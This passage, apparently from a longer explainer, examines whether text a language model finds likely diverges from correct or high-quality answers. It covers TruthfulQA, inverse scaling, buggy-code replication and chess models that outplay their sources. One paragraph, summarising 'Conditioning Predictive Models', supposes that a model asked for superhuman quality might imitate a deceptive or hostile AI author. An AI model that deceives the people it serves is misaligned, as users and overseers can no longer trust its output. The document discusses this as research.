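# Likely Human Text and Good Answers: Whether the Two Come Apart as Language Models Improve

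## What do "likely text" and "good answer" each measure?

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers build one in two broad stages. In pretraining, the program learns to predict how documents continue, using a very large collection written mostly by people. The result is called a base model. In post-training, developers use example answers, people's preferences or checked results to train the base model to answer a question rather than just continuing the text.

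The plausibility of a language model's answer is easy to confuse with its quality. Plausibility is how probable the answer is as a continuation of the preceding text, normally as scored by a base model. Quality is how good the answer is by some stated measure, such as correctness. Pretraining optimizes for plausibility and users want quality, so it matters how far the two agree, and whether they agree less once models outperform the people whose writing they learned from.

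Take the question of which is heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give it as an example of a prompt that may be rare in training text and may draw wrong answers from some models. Answers to it can fall into any of four cases:

| | Good (correct) | Bad (incorrect) |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | "They weigh the same." | "The lead." |
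| Implausible | "Neither: it is 7,000 grains against 7,000 grains." | "The feathers, by eleven kilograms." |

The rows here are based on judgement, not on any model's scores, and the likely reply would change with the context. On a web page of riddles and solutions, "they weigh the same" is the likely reply. In a transcript of six-year-olds talking, "the lead" may well be more likely, though the correct answer is the same in both places.

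### From tokens to the probability of a text

A model works on tokens: words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, which in GPT-2, an OpenAI model of 2019, had about 50,000 entries. Given some text, the model outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of these steps:

$$P(y \mid x) = P(y_1 \mid x)\, P(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\, P(y_3 \mid x, y_1, y_2) \cdots$$

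In principle, predicting one token at a time can produce any distribution over texts, including one over excellent answers. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) point out in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that this follows from the chain rule of probability. Training may still fail to find the right predictor, as it did on a simple path-finding puzzle they built.

The product of many probabilities is tiny, so researchers add their logarithms instead. Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection*, print the scores that a small base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, gave to a line of mathematical working: "But again, only some cases are covered." The log-probabilities of its eight tokens are −6.69, −4.38, −2.46, −0.96, −1.29, −0.81, −0.11 and −0.53. The opening "But" had a probability of about 0.12%, while the seventh token had about 90%. The log-probabilities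 add up to −17.23, a probability of roughly one in 30 million. The sentence is ordinary, but almost any particular sentence is improbable because so many others could have been written instead. Its score is therefore informative only when compared with the score of another text.

Length complicates that comparison. A log-probability is never above zero, so adding a token can only lower the total or leave it unchanged. Wang and colleagues give a second line of working that is 67 tokens long and averages −0.41 per token. Its total is about −27.5, far below the short sentence's −17.23, but its average is far above the short sentence's −2.15. Which line is "more plausible" depends on whether we add or average the log-probabilities, and neither figure has any bearing on which line is better mathematics.

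*Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) describes three corrections. One can divide an answer's total log-probability by its number of tokens, divide it by its number of bytes, or subtract the log-probability that the same answer has without the question, which leaves the part that the question contributed. The choice can raise or lower a model's score. In *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for testing models, a small model called Pythia-1B scored 26.1% on one multiple-choice test with raw totals and 31.4% with the subtraction. On another test, the subtraction lowered the model's score from 56.6% to 41.0%.

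Averaging also introduces a bias. Wang and colleagues took 16,000 worked solutions to 800 mathematics problems and used the usual methods to pick out those a model finds most natural. The methods favoured solutions with longer steps rather than better solutions, because the first token of a step is hard to predict and a long step dilutes its effect on the average. When they corrected for this, models trained on the selected solutions became more accurate. *LBR* (2026) reports the same pattern in systems that recommend products by generating their names. Raw totals favour short names, and dividing by length can shift the bias towards long ones.

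Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so more predictable text has lower perplexity. For the short sentence it is about 8.6, as if the model had been choosing at each step among eight or nine equally likely tokens.

### What pretraining rewards

The quantity that pretraining lowers is the cross-entropy loss. At each position in a real document, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 50% costs 0.69; a probability of 1% costs 4.61. Averaged over text $x$ from the human distribution $p$, the loss of a model $\hat p$ is

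$$\mathcal{L}(\hat p) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[-\log \hat p(x)\right].$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of people who write a reply to the feathers question put "the same" and 30% put "the lead", and treat each reply as a single token. A model that gives each reply 50% has a loss of 0.693. A model that gives them 70% and 30% has a loss of 0.611, and no model can do better, because that much uncertainty lies in the people themselves. This floor is the entropy of the text. The remainder, 0.082 for the fifty-fifty model, is the KL divergence between people and model, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

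$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \hat p) = \sum_x p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{\hat p(x)}.$$

The value of cross-entropy depends on which distribution comes first. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) states the general rule that cross-entropy equals entropy plus KL divergence. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) describes the loss approaching the entropy from above.

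A model that gives the correct answer, "the same", a probability of 99% has a loss of 1.39, twice that of the model that tosses a coin. Its loss is large each time a person writes "the lead". *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) calls this loss a coverage metric because, to score well, a model must assign probability to as much as possible of what people write. Being correct improves the score only to the extent that people tend to write correct things in that context.

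People are also bad at predicting text in this way. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people make 18,530 guesses at the next token of web pages. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 56% for GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020. Seven people who spent about five hours each did no better than the rest. Awkward tokens explain some of the gap, which narrowed considerably when the researchers kept only whole words. Still, even a very small model predicted tokens better than every participant, although researchers at the time ranked language models below people at answering questions and writing code.

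### From a base model to an answer

A language model writes by drawing a token from its probabilities, appending it to the text and repeating. In training, it predicts each token from the true preceding text, but in use it predicts from its own output, including any mistakes. If each token had a 1% chance of departing from a reference answer, Bachmann and Nagarajan's formula gives a chance of about 87% that a 200-token reply departs from it somewhere. A departure from one reference answer is not necessarily a mistake, and Bachmann and Nagarajan add that a procedure for checking and backtracking might repair actual mistakes.

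Temperature is a setting that changes how the model draws each token. The software raises each token's probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. At a temperature of 0.5, the 70% and 30% in the feathers example become 84% and 16%. Near zero, the model always gives the most common reply, so a low temperature works like a majority vote among the writers.

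The mode is the most probable complete text, and choosing the most likely token at each step can miss it. Suppose an answer can open with A (60%) or B (40%), and the best continuation has a probability of 40% after A and 90% after B. Choosing the most likely token first gives A, but the mode opens with B, because 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 is greater than 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, therefore distinguish methods that favour likely tokens from methods that search for likely texts.

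Post-training changes the probabilities a model assigns to text. Many methods use a reward, a number that indicates how good an output is, often from a second model that developers have fitted to people's preferences. Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024) describe the standard setup in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, where training raises the average reward but penalizes KL divergence from the base model. After this training, the probabilities are no longer a straightforward estimate of what people write, which is the reason to score plausibility with a base model.

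### Three things called plausibility

Ideally, we would measure the probability of a text under the true distribution of human writing, meaning how often people in the same context would write exactly that text. Nobody can look this up, because a collection of documents contains at most one continuation for most contexts of any length. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* makes the related point that the documents alone cannot show how much of a model's loss comes from people's unpredictability and how much comes from the model's error. Researchers have to ask people in order to separate the two.

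Researchers can compute only the probability of a text under a particular model. This probability is an estimate of how often people write that text, and it reflects the model's training data and errors. If two base models give different probabilities for the same sentence, at least one of the estimates is wrong.

Whether readers believe a person wrote a text is a separate measure from how likely the text is or how good an answer it gives. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), participants held five-minute text conversations with a person and a program at once, then picked which one was the person. When instructed to act as an introverted young person who uses slang, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was picked as the human 73% of the time. Without that persona, it was picked 36% of the time. One participant chose a conversation partner as the human because it had made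 an error, so a mistake can make a text more convincing by this measure.

Whether text seems human depends on who reads it. Most readers are bad at telling whether a person or an AI wrote something. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies and found that only two of 24 results on text were clearly above chance. Practice seems to help a great deal, though. *Beyond Detection* (2026) cites an experiment in which five people who regularly write with language models judged 300 articles by majority vote and got one wrong.

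An older experiment shows that one of these quantities can improve while another worsens. In *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019) generated passages with GPT-2 in several ways. When they allowed only the 40 likeliest tokens at each step, human raters correctly distinguished machine text from human text 64% of the time, and a trained classifier did so 88% of the time. When they allowed every token, the raters' accuracy rose to 71% and the classifier's fell to 79%. Excluding the unlikely tokens removed the blunders that people notice, but it also made the text greatly overuse common words, a pattern that software detects and people overlook. The restricted passages, made of tokens the model rated as likely, were therefore more convincing to readers but distributed less like human writing.

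### Three measures of quality

Correctness is the simplest measure of a good answer where someone can check it. Even then, Biderman and colleagues stress that people can express one idea in many ways, and that the best tools for recognising when two wordings agree are the models being tested. Test designers avoid this problem by using multiple-choice questions, comparison with a reference answer or, more rarely, a program that verifies the result. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks mark answers simply right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". Under such marking, a model that guesses when unsure outscores an otherwise identical one that abstains.

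Task success is measured by an outcome, such as a won game or a change to a program that passes its tests, instead of by comparison with a reference answer. SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, counts any repair that passes the tests, however strange it would look to a programmer, so a repair earns no credit for resembling human work.

Ratings can cover qualities that the other measures cannot, such as style or helpfulness, but they are the least independent of plausibility. In the experiment in *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), readers compared human and machine translations of literary passages and could not reliably tell which was which. Yet in 28 of 30 comparisons they thought the version they preferred was the human one, including all 11 cases in which they preferred the machine's. They may have liked what seemed human, or they may have assumed that a person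 had translated what they liked; the figures fit both explanations. Either way, high ratings go with an impression of human authorship, and it is hard to separate the two using ratings alone.

### Three claims about coming apart

One claim is that ranking two answers to a question by likelihood may put the worse one first. Tan and colleagues describe the opposite assumption, which is common in the field, as two steps. The first is that text more probable under a model of human writing should be more human-like, and the second is that readers should therefore judge it better. The first step fails in the GPT-2 experiment, and the second fails in the case of "the lead", at least if quality means correctness.

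How often the ranking fails depends on which answers are compared. Zenn and Geiping tested several families of models on six benchmarks. Across different questions in a benchmark, answers to which a model assigned higher probability were often more correct, though for base models the relation reversed on a test of following instructions. Among repeated answers to the same question, the correlation between probability and correctness centred on zero, except on one mathematics benchmark. A model's probabilities therefore predicted which questions it would get right better than which of its answers to a question was right. However, the repeated answers were sampled at low temperature, so all of them were fairly likely, and the result doesn't show how the model would score a good answer that it almost never produces.

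What researchers call an imitation ceiling is a separate claim, about average quality. If a model reproduces the human distribution exactly, its answers are by definition as good on average as what people write in the same context. In the invented example, it is right 70% of the time. This equality holds only when answers are sampled from that distribution unchanged. At a temperature of 0.5, the same model is right 84% of the time. The equality also doesn't apply to the best answer in a batch. Such a ceiling could exist even if the likelier answer were always the better one.

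The most ambitious claim is that the gap widens as models improve. Testing it requires several models of different ability, the same measures of plausibility and quality for all of them, and a definition of the gap, such as a weakening correlation or a growing share of good answers that a base model scores as improbable. Zenn and Geiping's data suggest that the correlation doesn't weaken. The link between probability and correctness across questions tended to be stronger where accuracy was higher, and the correlation between the strength of that link and accuracy was 0.66 for base models and 0.59 for post-trained ones. But accuracy can be higher because the benchmark is easier or because the model is more capable, and this trend doesn't separate the two. The models were also small, with at most about 8 billion parameters, and people already knew the answers to the questions.

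## Do larger models copy human mistakes more faithfully?

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people write, and people write many false things. Larger models usually predict text better, so they may also predict the false parts better. Whether this makes their answers worse depends on how common the mistake is. In the feathers example, 70% of writers answer correctly, and a model that starts out guessing at random between the two answers improves as it learns this. If 70% of writers answered "the lead" instead, the model would fall from 50% correct to 30% as it learned to match them, and at a temperature near zero it would always be wrong. Researchers call it inverse scaling when performance on a task falls as models grow.

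### Do larger models predict what people would?

The argument assumes that larger models come closer to people. Psychologists measure people's predictions with the cloze task, in which participants read the start of a sentence and type the next word. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) compares such responses with the predictions of base models from the Pythia family, ranging from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It covers 3,085 sentence openings with at least 100 human responses each.

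For "He hated bees and feared encountering a", the most common human responses were "hive", "swarm", "bee", "nest" and "wasp". The largest model's top five included "swarm", "bee" and what look like the first pieces of "hive" and "wasp". A model with 160 million parameters had "new" and "pest" among its top five. Larger models' rankings of words generally agreed better with people's. The agreement was still moderate at best, with a correlation of about 0.48, and words that three-quarters of people typed got an average probability of only about 25%. Jacobs and Grobol scored just the first piece of each word, which can only overstate the word's probability, so the shortfall is probably real.

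Larger models therefore matched people's guesses more closely, at least up to 2.8 billion parameters. But pretraining targets the words in documents, which are not the same as the guesses people make in an experiment. Nair and Oh (2026), in *Clozing the Gap*, found that model probabilities predict the effort of reading a word better than people's guesses do, partly because a sample of guesses is too coarse to give useful probabilities for rare words. Larger models tend to predict reading effort worse than smaller ones, according to earlier work that Jacobs and Grobol cite. Whether a larger model is "more human" therefore depends on which human behaviour it is compared with.

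### Misconceptions in TruthfulQA

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), the best-known test of inverse scaling, consists of 817 questions written because some people answer them falsely, on subjects ranging from health and law to conspiracy theories. Lin and colleagues call a false answer an "imitative falsehood" if it is likely given the text a model learned from. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered only "You smash a mirror", which is true but uninformative, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

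Each model answered at temperature zero, and the researchers judged the answers by a strict standard of literal truth. "No comment" counted as true but uninformative. The four sizes of GPT-3 scored as follows:

| GPT-3 parameters | True | Informative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
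| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |

A human participant with internet access gave 94% true answers. The larger models were clearly less truthful, but useful true answers were a little more common from the largest model than from the smallest. Answers that were true only because they contained almost no information fell from about 23% of the total to about 2%, and were mostly replaced by false statements.

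The way the questions were selected also puts the largest model at a disadvantage. For 437 of them, Lin and colleagues tested drafts on the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 and discarded those it consistently got right. On the other 380, the 175-billion model's average truth score was 0.284, compared with 0.378 for the smallest model and 0.258 for the 6.7-billion one, so scores still declined with size, but the decline stopped before the largest model. GPT-Neo/J, a separate model family that wasn't used in the filtering, fell from 43.6% true answers at its smallest size to 26.8% at its largest. When the researchers changed one to three words in each question to make it ordinary trivia, larger models did better, so the form of the questions probably didn't cause the decline.

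In a multiple-choice version of the test, Lin and colleagues measured plausibility directly by comparing the probabilities each model gave to true and false reference answers. Larger models again did worse, and none did significantly better than random guessing, so the models scored the misconceptions as at least as plausible as the truth.

### Buggy code and memorized phrases

Code quality can be judged more objectively than prose quality, because a program can be run. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced Codex, a family of GPT models that OpenAI trained further on public code. In one experiment, the researchers preceded a programming problem with examples of either sound code or code with subtle bugs, such as a loop that runs once too often. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, and the gap grew with model size. An instruction to write correct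 code helped only a little.

The same model wrote better code after better examples, so a lack of ability does not explain the gap. The researchers thought it unlikely that strange input caused the gap, because public code is full of bugs like the ones they planted. The simplest explanation is that buggy code is likely to be followed by more buggy code.

Later work found the same tendency in other models. Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, changed operators in partly written programs so that each contained a potential bug. One such change cut the pass rate of a 2-billion-parameter code model by more than half. Working around the bug also makes the task harder, which may explain part of the drop. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) tested seven models on places in real programs where programmers had made mistakes.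 On average, the models produced about 151 correct completions and 149 buggy ones, and 44% of the bugs were identical to the ones the programmers had made. These figures show that models reproduce human bugs, but not that larger models do so more.

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a public contest to find other tasks on which larger models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the 11 winners from 99 entries. All 11 won third prizes because none met the criteria for a higher one. Models were scored on most tasks by the probability they gave to the correct option compared with the wrong one. Human checkers agreed with the official answers on at least 98% of the examples they saw.

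McKenzie and colleagues attributed only one of the 11 tasks to models imitating undesirable patterns in human text. It tests modus tollens: if John has a pet, then he has a dog; he doesn't have a dog; therefore he doesn't have a pet. The argument is valid, but people often get such inferences wrong. Accuracy fell from close to 100% in smaller models to close to 0% in larger ones. But the correct answer was "Yes" in every example, so a general drift towards "No" would have produced the same drop.

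Several of the other tasks give an instruction that conflicts with a familiar text. In one, the model must complete "Absence makes the heart grow" as a quote that ends in the word "heavy". Larger models were more likely to favour "fonder", which completes the proverb correctly but doesn't follow the instruction. A plausible continuation can therefore be a bad answer even when the training text is correct.

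### Which of these trends reversed

Some of the declines reversed in a larger model. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested Google's PaLM, which was trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the contest, on the 11 prize tasks. Performance on six tasks fell with size and then recovered, one task improved throughout, and four still got worse. When the prompt included a single worked example, performance on those four leveled off or recovered.

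Wei and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that many of the tasks contain an easier task that a model can do instead of the real one. On this account, a small model can do neither and answers more or less at random. A medium-sized model does the easy task, such as answering a question as if the word "not" were missing, and so is reliably wrong. A large model takes the "not" into account. If this is right, inverse scaling on these tasks ends once models are large enough. The recovery was often incomplete, though, and PaLM's largest model frequently did no better than its smallest. GPT-4 was nearly perfect on modus tollens, but McKenzie and colleagues found that it did worse than every GPT-3 model on the quotation task.

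TruthfulQA scores have also turned upwards. Amin (2026), in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, compared public test scores for 63 base models in 16 families. In 14 families with conventional training data, TruthfulQA scores fell as general ability rose among the smaller models, but the two rose together among the larger ones. The turn came at about 0.12 billion parameters in the OPT family and 7 billion in Falcon. The estimate for Pythia was 3.5 billion, but its uncertainty range was 2.9 to 13.4 billion, which extends past the size of the largest Pythia model.

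Model families with carefully selected training text, such as Microsoft's Phi, showed no decline at any size in the comparison. Amin attributes much of this to the selection but acknowledges that other parts of the training also changed. If this explanation is right, falsehoods became less plausible to these models because their training text contained fewer of them, rather than because the models learned to resist plausible falsehoods.

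*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (August 2026) fits the reversal, reporting that accuracy rose with size within every family of small models tested. Misconceptions still misled the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, which scored 22.4% on TruthfulQA, where guessing would give about 26%. Some of the improvement since 2021 may come from models having seen the questions and answers in training, since both have been on the web for five years.

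Larger models still do worse than smaller ones on some problems, a pattern called inverse scaling. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identified 115 such problems in standard benchmarks, making up between 3.9% and 11.3% of each benchmark. On these problems, Llama models with up to 13 billion parameters scored 48–68%, while those with 70 billion or more scored 41–54%. Selecting problems by their outcome will always turn up some cases like this. The paper's title also suggests a cause other than copied mistakes, since limiting the length of answers reversed the ranking.

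Reasoning before answering often helps, but not reliably. Given a worked example that included the reasoning, PaLM models of every size almost always answered modus tollens questions correctly. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), models did well on standard probability exercises and much worse on counterintuitive ones that need only elementary methods. Models that reasoned explicitly were generally more robust on the counterintuitive ones. But *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) presents tasks designed so that accuracy falls as models reason for longer.

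### When the right answer is improbable text

A model can produce likely text instead of a correct answer even where people have no misconception for it to copy. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on tasks with exactly one right answer and a fixed procedure for finding it. The experiments varied how plausible the right answer was as text and measured how often GPT-4 produced it. One task was to decode a shift cipher, in which every letter moves the same number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sequence of words and 13% when it was an improbable one. When the task was to reverse a list of words, the figures were 97% and 53%.

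The task's frequency also mattered. A shift of 13 places is over 100 times as common on the web as a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence encoded with the common shift. When the same sentence was encoded with the rare shift, it produced a fluent but wrong line about not being prepared for the apocalypse. McCoy and colleagues attribute such errors to pretraining. A bias towards likely text is often useful, since most messages people encode are ordinary sentences and context helps to settle a doubtful letter, but it reduces accuracy when the message is odd.

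The effect persisted in an early reasoning model. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to work through problems in steps. On the cipher, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It was about twice as accurate on the most probable answers as on the least probable, compared with about four times for GPT-4, but the gap in percentage points was no smaller (45 for o1-preview, 38 for GPT-4). o1-preview also used more reasoning tokens when the answer was improbable.

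o1-preview had much less trouble with rare tasks than GPT-4 did. It sorted words into reverse alphabetical order about as well as into alphabetical order, but when McCoy and colleagues used only words beginning with "i", it did substantially better at alphabetical order. They could not tell whether this bias arose while the model wrote out its reasoning or when it produced its answer. o1-preview dates from September 2024, and the effect may be much smaller in current models.

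### Asking for a better author

These results treat "what people write" as a single thing, but a base model's prediction depends on who seems to be writing. If $a$ stands for a kind of author, the probability of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_a P(a \mid x)\, P(y \mid a, x).$$

Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that half the people who answer the feathers question are careful and right 95% of the time, while the other half are careless and right 45% of the time. Together they are right 70% of the time. A prompt that implies a 90% chance that the author is careful raises the model's accuracy from 70% to 90%, though the model has learned nothing new. A chess rating at the top of a game record can work the same way.

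The formula also suggests why Codex did worse after buggy examples. Bugs are evidence of a careless programmer, and a larger model may be better at detecting that evidence. An instruction to write correct code is weaker evidence about the programmer, because careless programmers also intend to write correct code.

Lin and colleagues tried this approach on the largest GPT-3 model. A prompt that encouraged truthful answers raised the share of true answers from 20.4% to 58.1%, and a prompt that encouraged false ones lowered it to 12.5%. But the truthful prompt raised the share of answers that were both true and informative only from 18.2% to 21.4%. It mostly made the model more reticent, so that it answered "I have no comment" where it had repeated a myth under the default prompt.

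Developers can label the author's quality in the training data instead of only hinting at it in a prompt. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* proposed labelling code by quality and then asking the model for code with the high-quality label. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested the general method, called conditional training, in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. An automatic scorer rated each segment of the training text, and the researchers put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. The model still learned to predict the bad text, but it also learned which kind of text follows each marker. To get an answer, the researchers supplied the "good" marker and let the model continue.

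They tried this on three faults: toxic language, leaks of personal information and Python code that breaks a style guide. Conditional training reduced the rate of undesirable text by up to a factor of ten compared with ordinary pretraining, while maintaining performance on other tasks. It also worked much better than pretraining a model normally and correcting it afterwards. This is good evidence that plausible text can be better text when the context specifies quality. But the models were small, and a "good" marker is only as informative about quality as the automatic scorer that assigns it, which can recognize toxic language far more easily than a false claim about medicine.

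### When no author is good enough

A model cannot do better than the best author in its training text just by choosing which author to imitate. In the invented example, the limit is 95%, however strongly the prompt points to a careful writer. A model may outperform its sources in other ways, such as by averaging out different people's errors. But if someone asks for a proof that no person has been able to find, the training text contains no author who wrote such things, so the model has to extrapolate from the difference between weak and strong mathematicians. The loss on existing documents does not directly measure whether it extrapolates correctly.

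Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, consider a model that predicts documents by inferring how the world could have produced them. They argue that if the prompt describes a text far beyond human ability, the most likely explanation may be that an AI wrote it rather than a human.

An example with invented numbers shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose AI systems write one document in 1,000 and people write the rest. One AI document in 1,000 reaches the required standard, but only one human document in a billion does. AI systems then wrote about 99.9% of the documents that reach the standard. A prompt that requires high enough quality can therefore make an AI the probable author even when AI text is rare.

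Hubinger and colleagues worry about what kind of AI the model would then predict. If it accurately predicts what a deceptive or hostile system would write, its output will be deceptive or hostile too, and could still be very good by the user's measure. One remedy they discuss is to ask for a less impressive answer, so that the most likely author is still a capable person, perhaps one with a lot of time, but this gives up part of what the user wanted. The argument is also theoretical. It depends on the model inferring authors in this way, and post-training may change how the model responds to such a prompt. If the argument holds, asking for a better human author can fail because the requested quality is itself evidence that the author isn't human.

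### What "human-written" means now

Ordinary web text could now realistically have an AI author as well. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) ran a detector on 10,000 English-language web pages from July 2026. It found significant signs of AI writing or editing on 10% of them, and on over a third of the pages that appeared after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In samples from 2026, the share was about 9% for .com addresses and about 1% for .edu and .gov.

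False alarms probably account for only a small part of the recent figure, because the detector flagged about 1% of .com pages in samples from 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT could have written any of them. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) reports a higher share. The firm Graphite analyzed 65,000 web addresses from 2020 to 2025 and found that AI-generated articles had been about as numerous as human-written ones since late 2024. Graphite counted articles and used a different detector, so the two results do not necessarily conflict.

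Neither figure measures the share of AI text in any model's training data, because developers filter web text before training on it, and some deliberately add model-written text, as in Phi's training set. Some text is also partly human and partly AI. A person may supply all the claims on a page and have a model rephrase them, and the model's wording will then repeat any mistakes in the person's claims.

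For a base model that learns from recent text, the distribution $p$ in the loss formula is therefore a mixture of people's writing and earlier models' writing. Such a model may copy mistakes that earlier models introduced and assign high probability to their stylistic habits. Bestvater and colleagues found that em dashes are about twice as frequent on the web as they were in 2023, and that the construction "it's not just X, it's Y" is nearly three times as frequent. Such sentences are now more plausible as web text, whether or not people writing unaided use them more. A researcher who wants a cleaner estimate of human plausibility can use an older base model such as Pythia, whose training text predates ChatGPT, but older models are weaker predictors of what people write.

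## Can a model that only imitates outperform the people it imitates?

Asking a model to write like a better author doesn't help when nobody in the training text could have written a good enough answer. A broader argument holds that a model trained only to imitate people can never outperform them, because even a perfect copy is only as good as the original. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) turns this argument into a theorem, which makes it easier to see what the limit depends on.

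### The ceiling as a theorem

The theorem concerns $k$ experts, where an expert is anyone, skilled or not, whose answers are in the training data. Given an input $x$, such as a chess position, expert $i$ gives the answer $y$ with probability $f_i(y \mid x)$. One expert, picked at random, answers each training input. The answers in the data then follow the average of the experts:

$$\bar f(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} f_i(y \mid x).$$

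A model with unlimited data, and no limit on what it can represent, gets the lowest possible cross-entropy loss by reproducing $\bar f$ exactly. Now give every answer a score for quality, and let $R(f)$ be the average score of answers sampled from $f$. Averaging the experts' probabilities also averages their scores, so

$$R(\bar f) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i).$$

The model does as well as the average expert, so it can't beat the best one. Zhang and colleagues call it "transcendence" when a model scores higher than its best expert, and the theorem rules this out in their setting.

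The proof assumes that every expert answers every input equally often and that the user samples at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. It also assumes that the training data cover every input the model will later receive and that the model fits the data perfectly. An imperfect fit usually lowers the score, although a model too small to learn people's more unusual mistakes might score higher as a result. Relaxing any of the other assumptions can raise the limit on the model's performance.

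### Voting by temperature

Suppose that, in one chess position, players choose the best move 40% of the time and make each of six different errors 10% of the time. A model that copies them and samples at temperature 1 also finds the best move 40% of the time. If it always plays the most likely move, it finds the best one every time, because each error is less common. Suppose instead that 55% of players make the same error, 40% find the best move and the remaining 5% make some other error. A model that always plays the most likely move then makes the common error every time. The table gives the share of best moves in both cases.

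| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six errors at 10% each | 40% | 73% | 100% |
| One error at 55%, another at 5% | 40% | 34% | 0% |

A low temperature works like a vote among the experts, and the best move wins if it gets more votes than any other move, even without a majority. Suppose three players each know the best move in a different third of all positions and otherwise pick at random among ten moves, including the best one. In any position, one player knows the best move and the other two guess, so the best move gets 40% of the total vote and every other move gets under 7%. A model that always takes the most likely move plays perfectly, while each player finds the best move only 40% of the time.

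Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They also prove that a model can outperform a single expert it learns from, at a low enough temperature, if that expert plays perfectly except for sometimes moving at random. In general, the model beats its best expert at every temperature up to some threshold below 1 if and only if always choosing the most likely answer would beat that expert.

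A low temperature makes a model favour more likely answers. This improves quality when people make different errors, because the better answer is then also the more likely one, but it makes answers worse when people share an error, as with the misconceptions in TruthfulQA. Whether a low temperature lets a model outperform the people it imitates therefore depends on whether they make the same errors, as well as how often they make them.

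### Chess models that outplayed their sources

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained chess models with 50 million parameters on games from the website Lichess. They limited each model's training data to players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models learned from the moves and results as plain text, without a board, rules or player ratings. Each played 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three reduced levels. A model lost if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

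At a temperature of 0.001, the models limited to players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached ratings of about 1500. By the usual rating formula, a player rated 1500 should score about 95% against one rated 1000, so the model limited to 1000 was much stronger than its best sources. The model limited to 1500 did not surpass its sources.

The researchers also looked at where the improvement came from. They took 100 games that the 1000 model had played at low temperature and compared each move with 100 alternatives sampled at temperature 1. By Stockfish's estimate, the average chance of winning was 39.95% after the low-temperature moves and 37.80% after the alternatives, a gain of 2.15 percentage points. The temperature made little difference in most positions, but in a few the gain was over five points. This fits the familiar view that weak players play reasonably until they blunder.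 Different players blunder in different ways, so voting removes many blunders.

Some of the difference between temperatures may arise because a lower temperature suppresses the model's own errors, since sampling one character at a time can easily spoil a move. But that can't explain why the model outplayed everyone in its training data. After about move 15, most positions occur only once in the data, so the model can't simply take a vote on each one, as in the worked example, and has to combine evidence from similar positions.

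Zhang and colleagues think the 1500 model failed because the players it learned from were too alike. On their account, a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500 player doesn't resemble a 2000 player who does. In positions that occurred often enough to compare, the stronger group's moves did vary less, but most of those positions were openings or endgames. A simpler possible explanation is that a model this small, playing without a board, can't get far above 1500 whatever it learns from.

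The experiment shows that a model can beat every individual it imitates. Zhang and colleagues caution that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not devise. Every good move in the worked example is one that many players already choose.

### Specialists and combined knowledge

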